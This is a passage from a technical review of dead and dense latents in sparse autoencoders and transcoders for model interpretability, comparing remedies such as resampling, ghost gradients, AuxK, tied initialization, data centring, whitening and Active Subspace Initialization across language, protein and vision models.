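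The sixth class is the latents aligned with the first principal component, which have no clear interpretation. Across the layers, the six classes together cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues think some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features, which would make them errors. They classified latents at only one width and one sparsity level per layer, so their results can't show whether the unexplained latents become more common at higher L0, where Cunningham and Conerly found most of the uninterpretable ones.

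## Resampling and auxiliary losses that revive dead latents

A latent that fires on no token gets no gradient from the ordinary loss, so reviving it usually takes an intervention. Researchers have either overwritten the weights of dead latents during training or added a second loss that depends on those latents. Both approaches can sharply reduce the number of dead latents, but it is harder to show that the revived latents are useful.

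### Resampling

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained ReLU autoencoders on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and each run took one million steps of 8,192 activation vectors. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they replaced dead latents by the following procedure:

1. List the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activation vectors.
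2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on a random sample of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each input a probability of being chosen that is proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw an input with these probabilities, scale it to unit length and use it as the latent's decoder column.
5. Point the latent's encoder in the same direction, with a fifth of the average length of the live latents' encoder vectors, and set its encoder bias to zero.
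6. Reset the optimizer's running averages for every weight and bias that has changed.

Because the loss is squared, an input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be chosen. The new latents therefore start out pointing at inputs the dictionary reconstructs badly. Their short encoder vectors keep their outputs small at first, so they interfere little with the rest of the dictionary.

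Even so, the loss jumped at each resampling, and training diverged when Bricken and colleagues resampled too often. One likely reason is that a latent with zero encoder bias fires on any input with a positive component along its direction, not only on inputs like the one it was copied from. The small outputs of thousands of such latents can then add up to a large error. Adam may also contribute. If its running averages restart from zero while its step counter keeps going, the first update is about three times the learning rate, the same as when a latent fires after a long inactive period.

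If a rare latent is mistaken for a dead one, overwriting it also destroys what it had learned. The long window makes this mistake less likely. If firings are independent, a working latent that fires on one token in 10 million has a 0.004% chance of staying silent for 102 million tokens, compared with 37% for 10 million.

Resampling gave better results than leaving dead latents alone or giving them new random weights, though Bricken and colleagues describe their evidence for such design choices as anecdotal. The last resampling came a tenth of the way through training, so the procedure could not revive latents that died later. Gao and colleagues instead spread four resamplings over the whole run when they trained ReLU and Gated dictionaries on GPT-2 small for comparison with TopK. Those dictionaries generally ended with no more dead latents than the TopK ones.

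Resampling doesn't always work this well. Many latents stayed dead in the resampled Gated dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton, who helped develop the original procedure, later wrote that very large autoencoders could easily have more than half their latents dead despite resampling.

### Ghost gradients

Jermyn and Templeton proposed ghost gradients as a replacement for resampling in the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes. The method adds a loss that trains dead latents without resetting their weights.

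Let *e* = *x* − *x̂* be the reconstruction error on a token, and let *D* be the set of latents that have not fired for 2 million tokens. The method runs the autoencoder a second time with only the latents in *D*, replacing the ReLU with an exponential:

$$g = \sum_{i \in D} \exp(h_i)\, v_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}} = s\,\lVert e - c\,g \rVert_2^2 .$$

The factor *c* scales the dead latents' combined output to half the length of *e*, and *s* makes the extra loss as large as the ordinary reconstruction loss. Both count as constants when the gradient is computed. The gradient on a dead latent's pre-activation is then

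$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}}}{\partial h_i} = -2\,s\,c\,\exp(h_i)\; v_i \cdot (e - c\,g).$$

An exponential is never zero, so even a latent with a negative pre-activation gets some gradient. Its pre-activation rises if its decoder direction points towards the part of the error not yet reconstructed, and falls if it points away. The same loss also turns the decoder directions towards the error.

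Jermyn and Templeton scaled the output to half the length of the error so that dead latents would tend to be pushed upwards. But according to the formula, raising all the dead pre-activations together lowers the loss only if *g* lies within 60 degrees of *e*. If the angle is larger, the decoder directions have to turn first.

The method left very few dead latents, and often none. Autoencoders trained with ghost gradients performed at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live latents, but the second pass roughly doubled the computation. Jermyn and Templeton argued that this could still be worthwhile for wide dictionaries. If half the latents in a resampled dictionary are dead, a dictionary half as wide trained with ghost gradients has as many live latents and takes about the same computation. Ghost gradients therefore take less computation per live latent when resampling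 leaves more than half the latents dead.

Within a month, Tom Conerly reported in the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that a bug had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so all of them received ghost gradients. Removing the bug made the training loss worse, so their benefit could not have come only from reviving dead latents. Conerly also reported that ghost gradients had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones.

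Anthropic then dropped ghost gradients because other changes had made them unnecessary. The March 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports that several earlier interventions no longer helped meaningfully after bug fixes and other changes to training. Anthropic added notices to its earlier posts on ghost gradients that refer readers to this update. By the April issue, the team used neither resampling nor ghost gradients. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, and neither method had lowered the loss. The new recipe included a gradual warm-up of the sparsity penalty.

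The dead fraction did not stay low as dictionaries grew: it was higher in Anthropic's two widest dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet later that year. The results from early 2024 therefore show that a better recipe can make revival unnecessary at moderate widths, but they don't establish this for every width.

### AuxK

Gao and colleagues designed AuxK for TopK autoencoders, where there is no sparsity penalty to adjust. Like ghost gradients, it asks dead latents to reconstruct the error that the live ones leave. On each token, it takes the *k*<sub>aux</sub> dead latents with the largest pre-activations, a set we can call *A*, and computes

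$$\hat{e} = \sum_{i \in A} h_i\, v_i, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2 .$$

In effect, the dead latents form a second TopK autoencoder that trains on the first one's reconstruction error. A latent becomes eligible for this auxiliary loss when it has not activated for 10 million tokens. The loss weight α is typically 1/32. Gao and colleagues set *k*<sub>aux</sub> to a power of two close to half the model dimension, which gave 512 for GPT-2 small, and found that training was not very sensitive to either setting.

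AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation, compared with roughly 100% for ghost gradients. Encoding accounts for most of the computation, and AuxK reuses the pre-activations the encoder has already computed for the ordinary loss. The auxiliary decoding step involves only a few hundred latents per token.

Large batches compensate for the small number of dead latents that AuxK trains on each token, even in a very wide dictionary. With a *k*<sub>aux</sub> of 512 and a batch of 131,072 tokens, the size that Gao and colleagues usually used, AuxK selects dead latents 67 million times per batch. If 1.8 million latents are dead, each is selected about 37 times on average, although those with large pre-activations are selected more often.

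Under AuxK, a dead latent learns a direction in which the error is large, and returns to the ordinary top *k* only when its pre-activation on some token exceeds that of a live latent. It then counts as alive and trains on the ordinary loss. If it goes another 10 million tokens without activating, AuxK applies to it again. AuxK doesn't reset any weights, so a rare but working latent that is wrongly classed as dead gets some extra gradient instead of being erased.

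Gao and colleagues tested the remedies on a dictionary of about 2 million latents for GPT-2 small, with *k* = 32. Their figure of up to 90% dead latents without remedies comes from this test. With AuxK, tied initialization (starting each latent's encoder parallel to its decoder) or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally fell. The early rise is unsurprising because AuxK cannot start until about 76 batches into training at the usual batch size, and many latents may die before then.

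Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reduction in dead latents to the combination of AuxK and tied initialization, so the low dead fractions in their dictionaries cannot be credited to AuxK alone. This includes the 7% in the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, which used both. They lacked the resources to train that dictionary to convergence. Since the number of dead latents kept falling during the smaller runs, longer training might have reduced the 7%.

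### Latents that AuxK cannot reach

AuxK is much less effective on activations with a large constant offset. Simon and colleagues attribute this to the ReLU that their version applies to dead latents before computing *ê*. A latent whose pre-activation is negative on every token contributes nothing to *ê* and gets no gradient from the auxiliary loss. Such a latent still depends on the shared bias. At mean offset ratios γ from 8 to 50, that bias approached the mean at nearly the same rate with and without AuxK.

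AuxK mainly prevents the new deaths that occur as the threshold for entering the top *k* falls. It sends gradient to latents that never enter the top *k* but still have positive pre-activations, which helps keep those pre-activations positive. At γ = 20, AuxK prevented nearly all of these new deaths. At γ = 30, it did not help because the threshold fell too steeply.

The results for ESM3, a protein model, fit this account well. At layer 24, where γ is about 8, around 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without AuxK. With AuxK, the share fell to about 25% and leveled off. The formula for initial death predicts that, at this offset, about 30% of latents start with negative pre-activations on every token, though some of ESM3's layers have somewhat fewer. A plateau at 25% is therefore about what we would expect if AuxK saved every latent except those that were dead at the start.

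A constant offset cannot fully explain the worst cases in the survey by Simon and colleagues, where AuxK left at least 75% of latents dead, because it can put at most about half of randomly initialized latents below zero on every token. The other dead latents must have dropped below zero during training or repeatedly failed to rank among the top k. The way AuxK selects latents may contribute to this. When the offset is large, the same few hundred dead latents have the largest pre-activations on nearly every token, so AuxK rarely selects the rest until those have revived.

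The synthetic experiments are less consistent. At γ = 40, one AuxK run reached a dead fraction close to zero after a sudden drop around step 800,000, while the run without AuxK never recovered in 2 million steps. But in a separate comparison of learning rates at the same offset, with 8,192 latents, more than 84% were dead at every rate except the highest, with or without AuxK. Simon and colleagues attribute the successful run to the gradient that AuxK gives stuck latents. This cannot be the whole explanation, because nearly half of all latents should start below zero at this offset, and AuxK sends no gradient to latents below zero.

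Ghost gradients didn't fix deaths caused by a mean offset either, although in principle they should reach latents with negative pre-activations. Simon and colleagues, who tested them on ReLU autoencoders, suspect the gradient is too small, since exp(*h<sub>i</sub>*) is tiny when *h<sub>i</sub>* is far below zero. Ghost gradients did help somewhat on some models with latents that died during training.

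In Anthropic's original formula, this would affect only some of the dead latents. If every dead pre-activation falls by the same amount, the factor *c* grows to compensate and the gradients don't change. A latent's gradient therefore depends on how far its pre-activation lies below those of the other dead latents. A large offset spreads the pre-activations widely, so the few dead latents closest to zero would receive nearly all the gradient.

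### Versions for other kinds of dictionary

JumpReLU autoencoders need a different remedy if many of their dead latents have negative pre-activations. Anthropic researchers proposed one in the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). Their "pre-act loss" penalizes each latent for every token on which it does not fire:

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_{i} \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - h_i)\,\lVert v_i \rVert_2 .$$

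The published formula has the latent's output in place of *h<sub>i</sub>*, but the name of the loss implies that the term should be the pre-activation. For a latent below its threshold, the loss lowers the threshold, raises the encoder bias and moves the encoder direction towards the current activation. Averaged over the tokens on which a dead latent is inactive, this moves the direction towards the mean activation, so the loss can work against the kind of shift that AuxK cannot overcome.

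Unlike AuxK, the pre-act loss does not depend on the reconstruction error, so it pushes a latent to fire on any token, whether or not firing would reduce that error. Live latents get the same push, since they too do not fire on most tokens. Each latent therefore accumulates this gradient on nearly every token, whereas the reconstruction loss trains it only when it fires, so the weight has to be very small. Anthropic used 3 × 10⁻⁶. The researchers found the loss extremely helpful in reducing dead latents, though they had not tested every part of their recipe separately.

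It was much less successful in a recent comparison on cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of a language model's processing block from that block's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads from one layer can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on all 36 layers of the language model Qwen3-8B-Base, with 32,768 latents per layer.

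The JumpReLU version used the pre-act loss, and 41.2% of its latents were dead. Three TopK versions used an adaptation of AuxK. Where Zhuo and colleagues report a dead fraction for these versions, during training or evaluation, it is between 3.0% and 3.2%. The window was about 8.2 million tokens.

This result doesn't isolate the effect of the auxiliary loss, because the JumpReLU transcoder also had a different activation function and a penalty that pulled L0 towards a target. Zhuo and colleagues report that many latents died when L0 fell too quickly, so they had to tune the penalty's strength over repeated runs. Their transcoders also have no bias terms, which removes the most direct way for the pre-act loss to raise a pre-activation that is always negative. Anthropic's recipe had an encoder bias, initialized so that every latent would fire at a chosen rate.

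The comparison does show that AuxK works when latents from different layers compete with one another. In the main method of Zhuo and colleagues, all 36 layers share a budget of 360 active latents per token, and the autoencoder selects the highest-scoring latents from any layer. With this shared budget, 3.2% of all latents were dead, compared with 3.0% when each layer had a fixed budget of 10. The difference was small even though the last layer averaged only 0.9 active latents per token under the shared budget, so its latents fired about a tenth as often and might have been expected to die more. Both percentages are averages over the whole transcoder, so they could still hide a higher share of dead latents in the last few layers.

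Each nested part of a Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the input on its own. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, these SAEs recovered the true features better than any other design, but their scores dropped at low L0. The researchers attribute the drop to dead latents rather than to the nesting, and they introduce a remedy that treats each nested part separately.

This might help because the usual Matryoshka loss has a reconstruction term for every nested part but only one auxiliary term for the whole dictionary. That auxiliary term trains a dead latent in the smallest part on the error that the full dictionary leaves, even though the smallest part alone leaves a larger and probably different error. A separate auxiliary term for each part would train the latent on the error that its own part leaves.

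### Whether revived latents are useful

A revived latent counts as alive if it fires once within the window, which is weak evidence that it represents anything. Bricken and colleagues used a stricter test. In one of their wide dictionaries, the latents' firing densities formed two clusters, around 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷. Almost all latents in the higher-density cluster seemed interpretable, but almost none in the other did. Resampling increased the number of latents in the higher-density cluster and lowered the total loss. This is fairly direct evidence that some resampled latents became useful, although the interpretability judgements were informal.

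The alive count can be misleading for the rarer cluster. Most latents of density 10⁻⁷ fire at least once in 10 million tokens, so most of that cluster would count as alive, even though Bricken and colleagues call such latents dead in practice. They also found that more of these latents died with longer training, so a dictionary's dead count can rise without the dictionary losing anything useful.

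Neel Nanda found an extreme example in a replication published alongside the original paper. None of the latents in his autoencoder were dead, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder direction, and 95% of them fired together on one input. Their decoder directions were indistinguishable from random ones. Anthropic's February 2024 notes attributed these latents to the L1 penalty, which suppressed them before they found a useful direction to reconstruct. A method that only makes such latents fire again would increase the number of live latents but add noise to the reconstruction.

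AuxK gives dead latents a better starting point because it trains them on the reconstruction error before they become active again. Gao and colleagues saw no second cluster of rarely firing latents in their TopK dictionaries, but they counted firings over only 15 million tokens. That is too few to detect a cluster at a density of about 10⁻⁷, where a latent would fire 1.5 times on average. AuxK also starts to act on latents at about that density, so it may have raised the density of such a cluster without making its latents more meaningful.

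Reconstruction error also provides indirect evidence. Gao and colleagues found that it was substantially worse when many latents died, so the latents that their remedies keep alive must, as a group, help reconstruction somewhat. This result doesn't distinguish revived latents from those that tied initialization kept alive throughout. Lower loss after adding ghost gradients is even harder to interpret, since Conerly's bug showed that they could improve training when applied to latents that had never died.

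Outside language models, one comparison shows that having fewer dead latents does not always mean having more useful ones. Rescaling every ESM3 activation to the same length cut the dead fraction from about 75% to about 20%, but Simon and colleagues found that the resulting dictionary captured fewer known biological concepts than the one trained without rescaling. Rescaling changes what the autoencoder has to reconstruct and is not a revival method, so AuxK might do better by the same measure.

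Researchers could test whether revived latents contribute as much as latents that never died. They would record which latents die and return during training, then remove each latent in turn from the trained autoencoder and measure how much the reconstruction error rises on the tokens where it fires. They would compare latents of the same density, because removing a rare latent changes the average error little, however well it works.

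## Initialization and centring of the data

Many latents die because of the encoder directions, the biases and the position of the data at the start of training. Changing these before the first step takes little computation and can prevent deaths that later revival methods fail to reverse.

### Tied initialization

A tied initialization sets the encoder matrix to the transpose of the decoder matrix, up to scale, so each latent's encoder and decoder directions start out parallel. The two matrices then train separately.

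Suppose that latent *i* has a unit-length decoder column *v<sub>i</sub>*, that its encoder starts as *w<sub>i</sub>* = *c v<sub>i</sub>*, and that no other latent fires. Let *a* = *v<sub>i</sub>* · (*x* − *b*<sub>pre</sub>) be the component of the input along the column. The latent's output is then *z* = *ca*, and firing changes the squared error by

$$z^2 - 2az = -c\,(2-c)\,a^2 .$$

This is negative for any *c* between 0 and 2, so each firing reduces the error. If the encoder direction is instead random and unrelated to *v<sub>i</sub>*, the output *z* carries no information about *a*, so the term 2*az* averages to zero and firing increases the error by *z*² on average.

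Initialization also affects whether the latent keeps firing. The encoder gradient raises a pre-activation when the remaining error has a positive component along *v<sub>i</sub>*. After the latent has fired, that component is *a* − *z*. With a tied start it equals (1 − *c*)*a*, which is positive if *c* is below 1. With an unrelated encoder it averages −*z*, so training begins by lowering the pre-activation, which makes the latent less likely to fire. When many latents fire together, each supplies only part of the reconstruction, so *c* has to be smaller. Gao and colleagues therefore scale the encoder so that reconstructions initially have the same norm as the inputs.

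In a test on GPT-2 small, using an autoencoder with 131,072 latents and *k* = 32, tied initialization substantially lowered the reconstruction error. Adding the scaling to tied initialization had no further effect, and the scaling alone slightly increased the error.

Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide TopK autoencoder with their initialization would be optimal before training, because every activation would already have a latent pointing in its direction. Real dictionaries are far from this limit. Among 131,072 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given activation has a cosine similarity of only about 0.16 with it, rising to about 0.19 with 16 million directions.

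A tied latent still has to fire before it can reduce error. Wang and colleagues' standard TopK autoencoders also start tied, yet about half of their 32,768 latents died on one attention output of Llama-3.1-8B.

### Starting the bias at the centre of the data

Simon and colleagues remove the constant shift in the pre-activations by starting the shared bias at the centre *m* of the activations instead of at zero. The pre-activation becomes

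$$h_i = w_i \cdot (x - m) + b_{\text{enc},i},$$

which varies around zero when the encoder bias is zero. This has the same effect as subtracting *m* from the data, with no extra computation once training begins. The bias no longer has to travel the long distance that makes recovery so slow.

Centring the data cut the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 83% to almost none on ESM3, and from 98% to less than 5% on AlphaFold3. The ESM3 share then stayed near zero throughout training, which AuxK alone did not achieve. Centring changed little in GPT-2's middle layer because that layer had few dead latents to begin with, but in layer 11 it cut the initial share from 33% to zero.

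Centring also improved what the dictionaries learned. Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders with *k* = 16 on a middle layer of ESM3 and checked them against 187 known biological concepts. They counted a concept as captured if at least one latent predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7, where F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Width | Concepts captured, uncentred | Concepts captured, centred |
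|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

*Biological concepts captured on ESM3, from Simon and colleagues.*

The centred dictionary of 2,048 latents captures more concepts than the uncentred one of 8,192. Quadrupling the width adds 12 concepts without centring and 27 with it. The number of live latents probably explains much of this. In a similar uncentred dictionary of 8,192 latents with *k* = 64, only about 1,400 were alive, fewer than a dictionary of 2,048 would have if all its latents were alive.

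Centring left more latents alive, but not all of them were interpretable. Simon and colleagues also scored each latent's coherence by using a second, independent model to measure how similar its most strongly activating inputs were to one another. In the centred ESM3 dictionary of 8,192 latents, about 5,000 scored above zero, compared with about 1,500 in the uncentred one. Almost no latents were dead after centring, so about 3,000 live ones had no measurable coherence.

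Simon and colleagues tested centring on synthetic data with known true features and a mean offset ratio γ of 40. The cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent averaged 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without. Centring also reduced the reconstruction error about tenfold and made the choice of learning rate matter less. With centring, fewer than 6% of the latents in dictionaries of 8,192 were dead at any learning rate across a hundredfold range.

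TopK autoencoders should gain more from centring as they get wider. With an offset of γ = 5 and *k* = 64, the formula for initial death gives 99.9% dead latents at a width of one million. If the data are centred and vary equally in all directions, every latent has the same chance, *k*/*n*, of reaching the top *k* on a token. At the same width, each latent would then fire about six times in 100,000 tokens on average, and only about 0.2% would look dead by not firing at all.

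This calculation applies only before training. Gao and colleagues started their shared bias at the geometric median of the data, but without AuxK or tied initialization, up to 90% of the latents in their dictionary of two million died. A centred start therefore doesn't prevent later deaths in a very wide dictionary.

Centring reduces dead latents in JumpReLU autoencoders too, but it can also make the autoencoders less sparse. The share of latents that were dead after training fell from 63% to zero on DINOv2-L, a vision model, and from 68% to zero on Stable Diffusion 3.5. It also reached zero on AlphaFold3 and Evo1, but L0 rose above 640, against a target of 64. Those two runs are therefore not evidence that latents can stay alive in a sparse JumpReLU dictionary.

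Centring should also reduce dense latents, because it removes the positive shifts that make some latents fire on almost every token at the start of training. Simon and colleagues report dead latents but not dense ones, so the size of this benefit after training is unknown.

### Mean or geometric median

The arithmetic mean minimizes the sum of squared distances to the data, so a few tokens with very long activation vectors can pull it far from the rest. The geometric median minimizes the sum of unsquared distances and is less affected by such outliers. Simon and colleagues found that the two are nearly the same in 15 of 19 models. In the other four, two versions of DINOv3 and two of the language model ModernBERT, unusual tokens made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the median.

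| Model and layer | Dead, no centring | Dead, arithmetic mean | Dead, geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

*Latents dead at initialization in the layers where the choice of centre matters most, with 8,192 latents and* k *= 64, from Simon and colleagues.*

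In three of the four layers, subtracting the mean was worse than not centring the data at all. Ordinary tokens in these layers lie far from the mean, so subtracting it gives them a new constant shift. The geometric median is safer and takes little compute, since Simon and colleagues estimate it from only 500 tokens.

### Whitening low-rank activations

Centring can't help latents that lose the TopK competition because the activations vary in only a few directions. PCA whitening removes this cause by rotating the centred activations onto their principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation:

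$$\tilde{x} = \Lambda^{-1/2} U^{\top} (x - m).$$

The columns of *U* are the principal components, and Λ holds their variances. Whitened activations have the same variance in every direction, so latents with encoder vectors of equal length have pre-activations of equal variance.

Simon and colleagues applied centring and whitening to 19 models. For each model, they reported the layer where centring left the most dead latents. The table shows a selection of these results.

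| Model and layer | Effective rank, % of dimension | Dead, raw | Dead, centred | Dead, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1, layer 14 | 0.07 | 95.9% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 1 | 0.12 | 74.6% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2-L, layer 1 | 1.30 | 55.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| ESM3, layer 1 | 1.44 | 98.9% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, layer 4 | 1.80 | 61.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaFold3 | 8.13 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
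| GPT-2, layer 11 | 45.53 | 32.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*Latents dead by TopK at initialization, with 8,192 latents and* k *= 64, from Simon and colleagues.*

Whitening left no dead latents at initialization in any of the 19 models. Rescaling each original coordinate to unit variance is not enough, because the coordinates remain correlated. On Evo1, it reduced the share of dead latents only from 73% to 49%.

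Whitening changes what the autoencoder learns to reconstruct. A direction that had a thousandth of another's variance counts equally in the loss after whitening, even if it contains mostly noise. Reconstruction errors on whitened data also can't be compared with errors on the original data. Saraswatula and Klindt found that whitening improved latent quality on SAEBench. Simon and colleagues cite this result but suspect that high-variance directions may contain more of the structure worth finding.

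Partial whitening might be a compromise. Simon and colleagues gradually evened out Evo1's variances, and the initial deaths disappeared once they raised each variance to a power of about 0.4. That power reduces a thousandfold difference in variance to about sixteenfold, so the strongest directions still have more influence.

### Active Subspace Initialization

Wang and colleagues developed Active Subspace Initialization (ASI) for the attention outputs of language models, where dead latents are especially common. It leaves the data and the loss unchanged and alters only the starting weights:

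1. Subtract the mean from a sample of activations and compute their singular value decomposition.
2. Keep the *d*<sub>init</sub> directions with the largest singular values.
3. Draw random decoder directions and project them onto the subspace that the kept directions span.
4. Copy the transposed decoder into the encoder, as in ordinary tied initialization.

Training can then move the latents anywhere in the full space. Wang and colleagues usually set *d*<sub>init</sub> to 768 for activations with 4,096 dimensions, and found that values from 256 to 2,048 worked well.

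Without ASI, wider dictionaries had a larger share of dead latents. On the attention output of layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, with an L0 of 64, 42% of latents were dead at a width of 16,384, 55% at 32,768 and 67% at 65,536. The number of live latents therefore grew as width to the power 0.58. On the residual stream at the same layer, the dead share rose from 2% to 19%, which gives an exponent of 0.86.

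The next table compares ASI with standard TopK training and with AuxK at one width, across two language models.

| Attention output | Dead latents: standard / AuxK / ASI | Normalized error: standard / AuxK / ASI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 7 | 25,836 / 98 / 5,308 | 0.3287 / 0.2980 / 0.2888 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 16,144 / 55 / 4 | 0.3337 / 0.3224 / 0.3168 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 15,542 / 332 / 27 | 0.2130 / 0.2024 / 0.2014 |
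| Qwen3-8B, layer 8 | 19,048 / 4 / 7 | 0.3123 / 0.2885 / 0.2853 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 26 | 16,286 / 66 / 566 | 0.3009 / 0.2813 / 0.2809 |

*Results for dictionaries of 32,768 latents with an L0 of 50, from Wang and colleagues.*

ASI gives the lowest reconstruction error in every row, even where AuxK leaves fewer dead latents. At layer 7, for example, 16% of the latents are dead with ASI and 0.3% with AuxK. Wang and colleagues conclude that the latents AuxK revives contribute little to reconstruction. The comparison doesn't isolate their effect, though, because ASI also gives better initial weights to latents that would have survived anyway.

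The advantage in reconstruction held at every width they tested, from about 16,000 to one million latents, but at the largest widths ASI alone left more dead latents than AuxK did. Combining ASI with SparseAdam, an optimizer that skips inactive latents, reduced the dead share at one million latents from 87% to below 1% and gave the lowest error at large widths. The reduction therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the initialization, which is consistent with the explanation that long gaps between firings kill latents in wide dictionaries.

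The additional live latents seem about as interpretable as the others. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in a blind rating of 100 latents, half from an ASI dictionary and half from a standard one, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

ASI may also work partly by reducing a mean offset. Wang and colleagues start both biases at zero, so a standard latent gets the full shift *w<sub>i</sub>* · μ, while a latent inside the active subspace is shifted only by the part of the mean in that subspace. Comparing ASI with and without centring would show how much this matters.

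The method needs a low L0 from the start. It helped JumpReLU autoencoders whose L0 was low throughout training, but did little for those whose L0 began high and fell gradually, and it failed for TopK when *k* began high. Wang and colleagues observed that latents drift out of the active subspace if L0 stays near half the model dimension for long. When L0 starts high, they recommend training on the leading principal components alone until L0 is near its target, then folding the projection into the weights and continuing in the full space.

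ASI also works poorly on the most extreme low-rank data. Simon and colleagues found that initializing in a 768-dimensional subspace barely changed the share of dead latents on Evo1, where a few directions still dominate that subspace. Only subspaces of one or two dimensions gave few dead latents, and these start the entire dictionary on a line or in a plane.

### Starting biases, thresholds and decoder lengths

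JumpReLU doesn't rank latents against each other, so the encoder bias can control how often each one fires at initialization. Anthropic's recipe of January 2025, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it, sets each bias so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/*n* of the data. This amounts to finding the value that the latent's pre-activation exceeds on that fraction of tokens, then choosing the bias that moves this value to the threshold.

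Such a bias cancels a constant shift and also compensates for low variance, because it is fitted to each latent separately. Unlike a centred shared bias, it does not add the mean to the reconstruction, so another part of the autoencoder still has to learn the mean.

The rule sets the initial L0 to 10,000 at every width, so initial density is inversely proportional to width. A dictionary of 131,072 latents starts at 7.6% and one of a million at about 1%. The sparsity penalty then has to reduce L0 by a factor of a hundred or more, which is the kind of schedule under which ASI stops helping. Below 10,000 latents the target density exceeds 100%, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used zero biases for their dictionaries of 4,096 latents.

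They also found JumpReLU very sensitive to the initial threshold and the initial length of the decoder columns. With Anthropic's threshold of 0.1 and decoder columns of length 0.1, about 200 of the 4,096 latents were dead on their synthetic data, and a similar number were dead on GPT-2 small. Raising both values to 0.5 greatly reduced the number of dead latents on the synthetic data, and replacing Anthropic's auxiliary loss with AuxK reduced it further.

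Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why the starting values matter so much. If the encoder starts in proportion to the decoder, multiplying both the decoder length and the threshold by five also multiplies every pre-activation by five, so the initial firing pattern doesn't change. The benefit would then have to arise during training. An Adam step of a given size may change a longer encoder vector proportionally less, making it less likely to push the latent permanently below its threshold.

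The evidence for the rest of Anthropic's recipe is also mostly practical. The post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* notes that the original description included no benchmarks, sample code or theoretical justification.

### Choosing a remedy from γ and effective rank

Simon and colleagues propose measuring γ and effective rank on a batch of activations before training. They suggest centring the data if γ is high, and also whitening it if effective rank is very low.

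The γ at which centring becomes necessary depends on the architecture and the width. With γ = 3 and 100,000 evaluation tokens, the formulas predict 8% dead latents in a ReLU autoencoder at any width. For TopK with *k* = 64, they predict 84% at 8,192 latents and 99% at a million. Starting the bias at the geometric median takes almost no compute, so it makes sense to do this at any γ.

Simon and colleagues suggest an effective rank of about 2% of the dimension as the cutoff for whitening. Their data support this cutoff better for ruling whitening out than for choosing it. After centring, no layer above the cutoff in their comparison had more than 1% dead latents. Of the eight layers below it, five had more than 20% and three had less than 3%. Counting the dead latents in a centred but untrained autoencoder is a more direct way to decide whether to whiten.

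The cutoff doesn't apply to the effective ranks that Wang and colleagues report. They compute effective rank from singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. Simon and colleagues use variances, which give a lower effective rank for the same data. For example, if one of 100 directions has ten times the standard deviation of the others, the effective rank is 88 using singular values and 20 using variances.

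A measurement before training also misses latents that die later. The attention outputs that Wang and colleagues studied are probably well above the 2% cutoff, yet about half of the latents died during standard training at a width of 32,768. ASI suits this intermediate case if L0 starts low. ASI helped little on residual streams with nearly full rank, where preventing the deaths that remain after centring requires changing the training itself.

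## Sparsity penalties and training schedules

Many latents stop firing during training. To prevent this, researchers have changed the shape of the sparsity penalty, how soon it reaches full strength, and the learning rate. TopK autoencoders have no sparsity penalty, but the choice of *k* has similar effects.

### Raising the L1 penalty gradually

Under an L1 penalty, training on a token raises a latent's pre-activation only if the reconstruction error has a component larger than λ/2 along the latent's decoder direction. Untrained latents rarely meet this condition. In Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, activations have an average length of √*d* and λ is 5, so the threshold is 2.5. The component of an activation along a random direction is typically about 1 and, if it is Gaussian, exceeds 2.5 on only about 0.6% of tokens. With tied initialization, a latent fires whenever this component is positive,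 so the full penalty would push it down on about 99% of its firings.

Anthropic instead starts λ at zero and raises it linearly over the first 5% of training. This gives latents time to turn towards directions with larger components before the penalty outweighs them. The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the activations, because scaling every activation by ten multiplies the squared error by 100 but the L1 penalty by only ten. The same λ can therefore be harmless on one model and kill latents on another.

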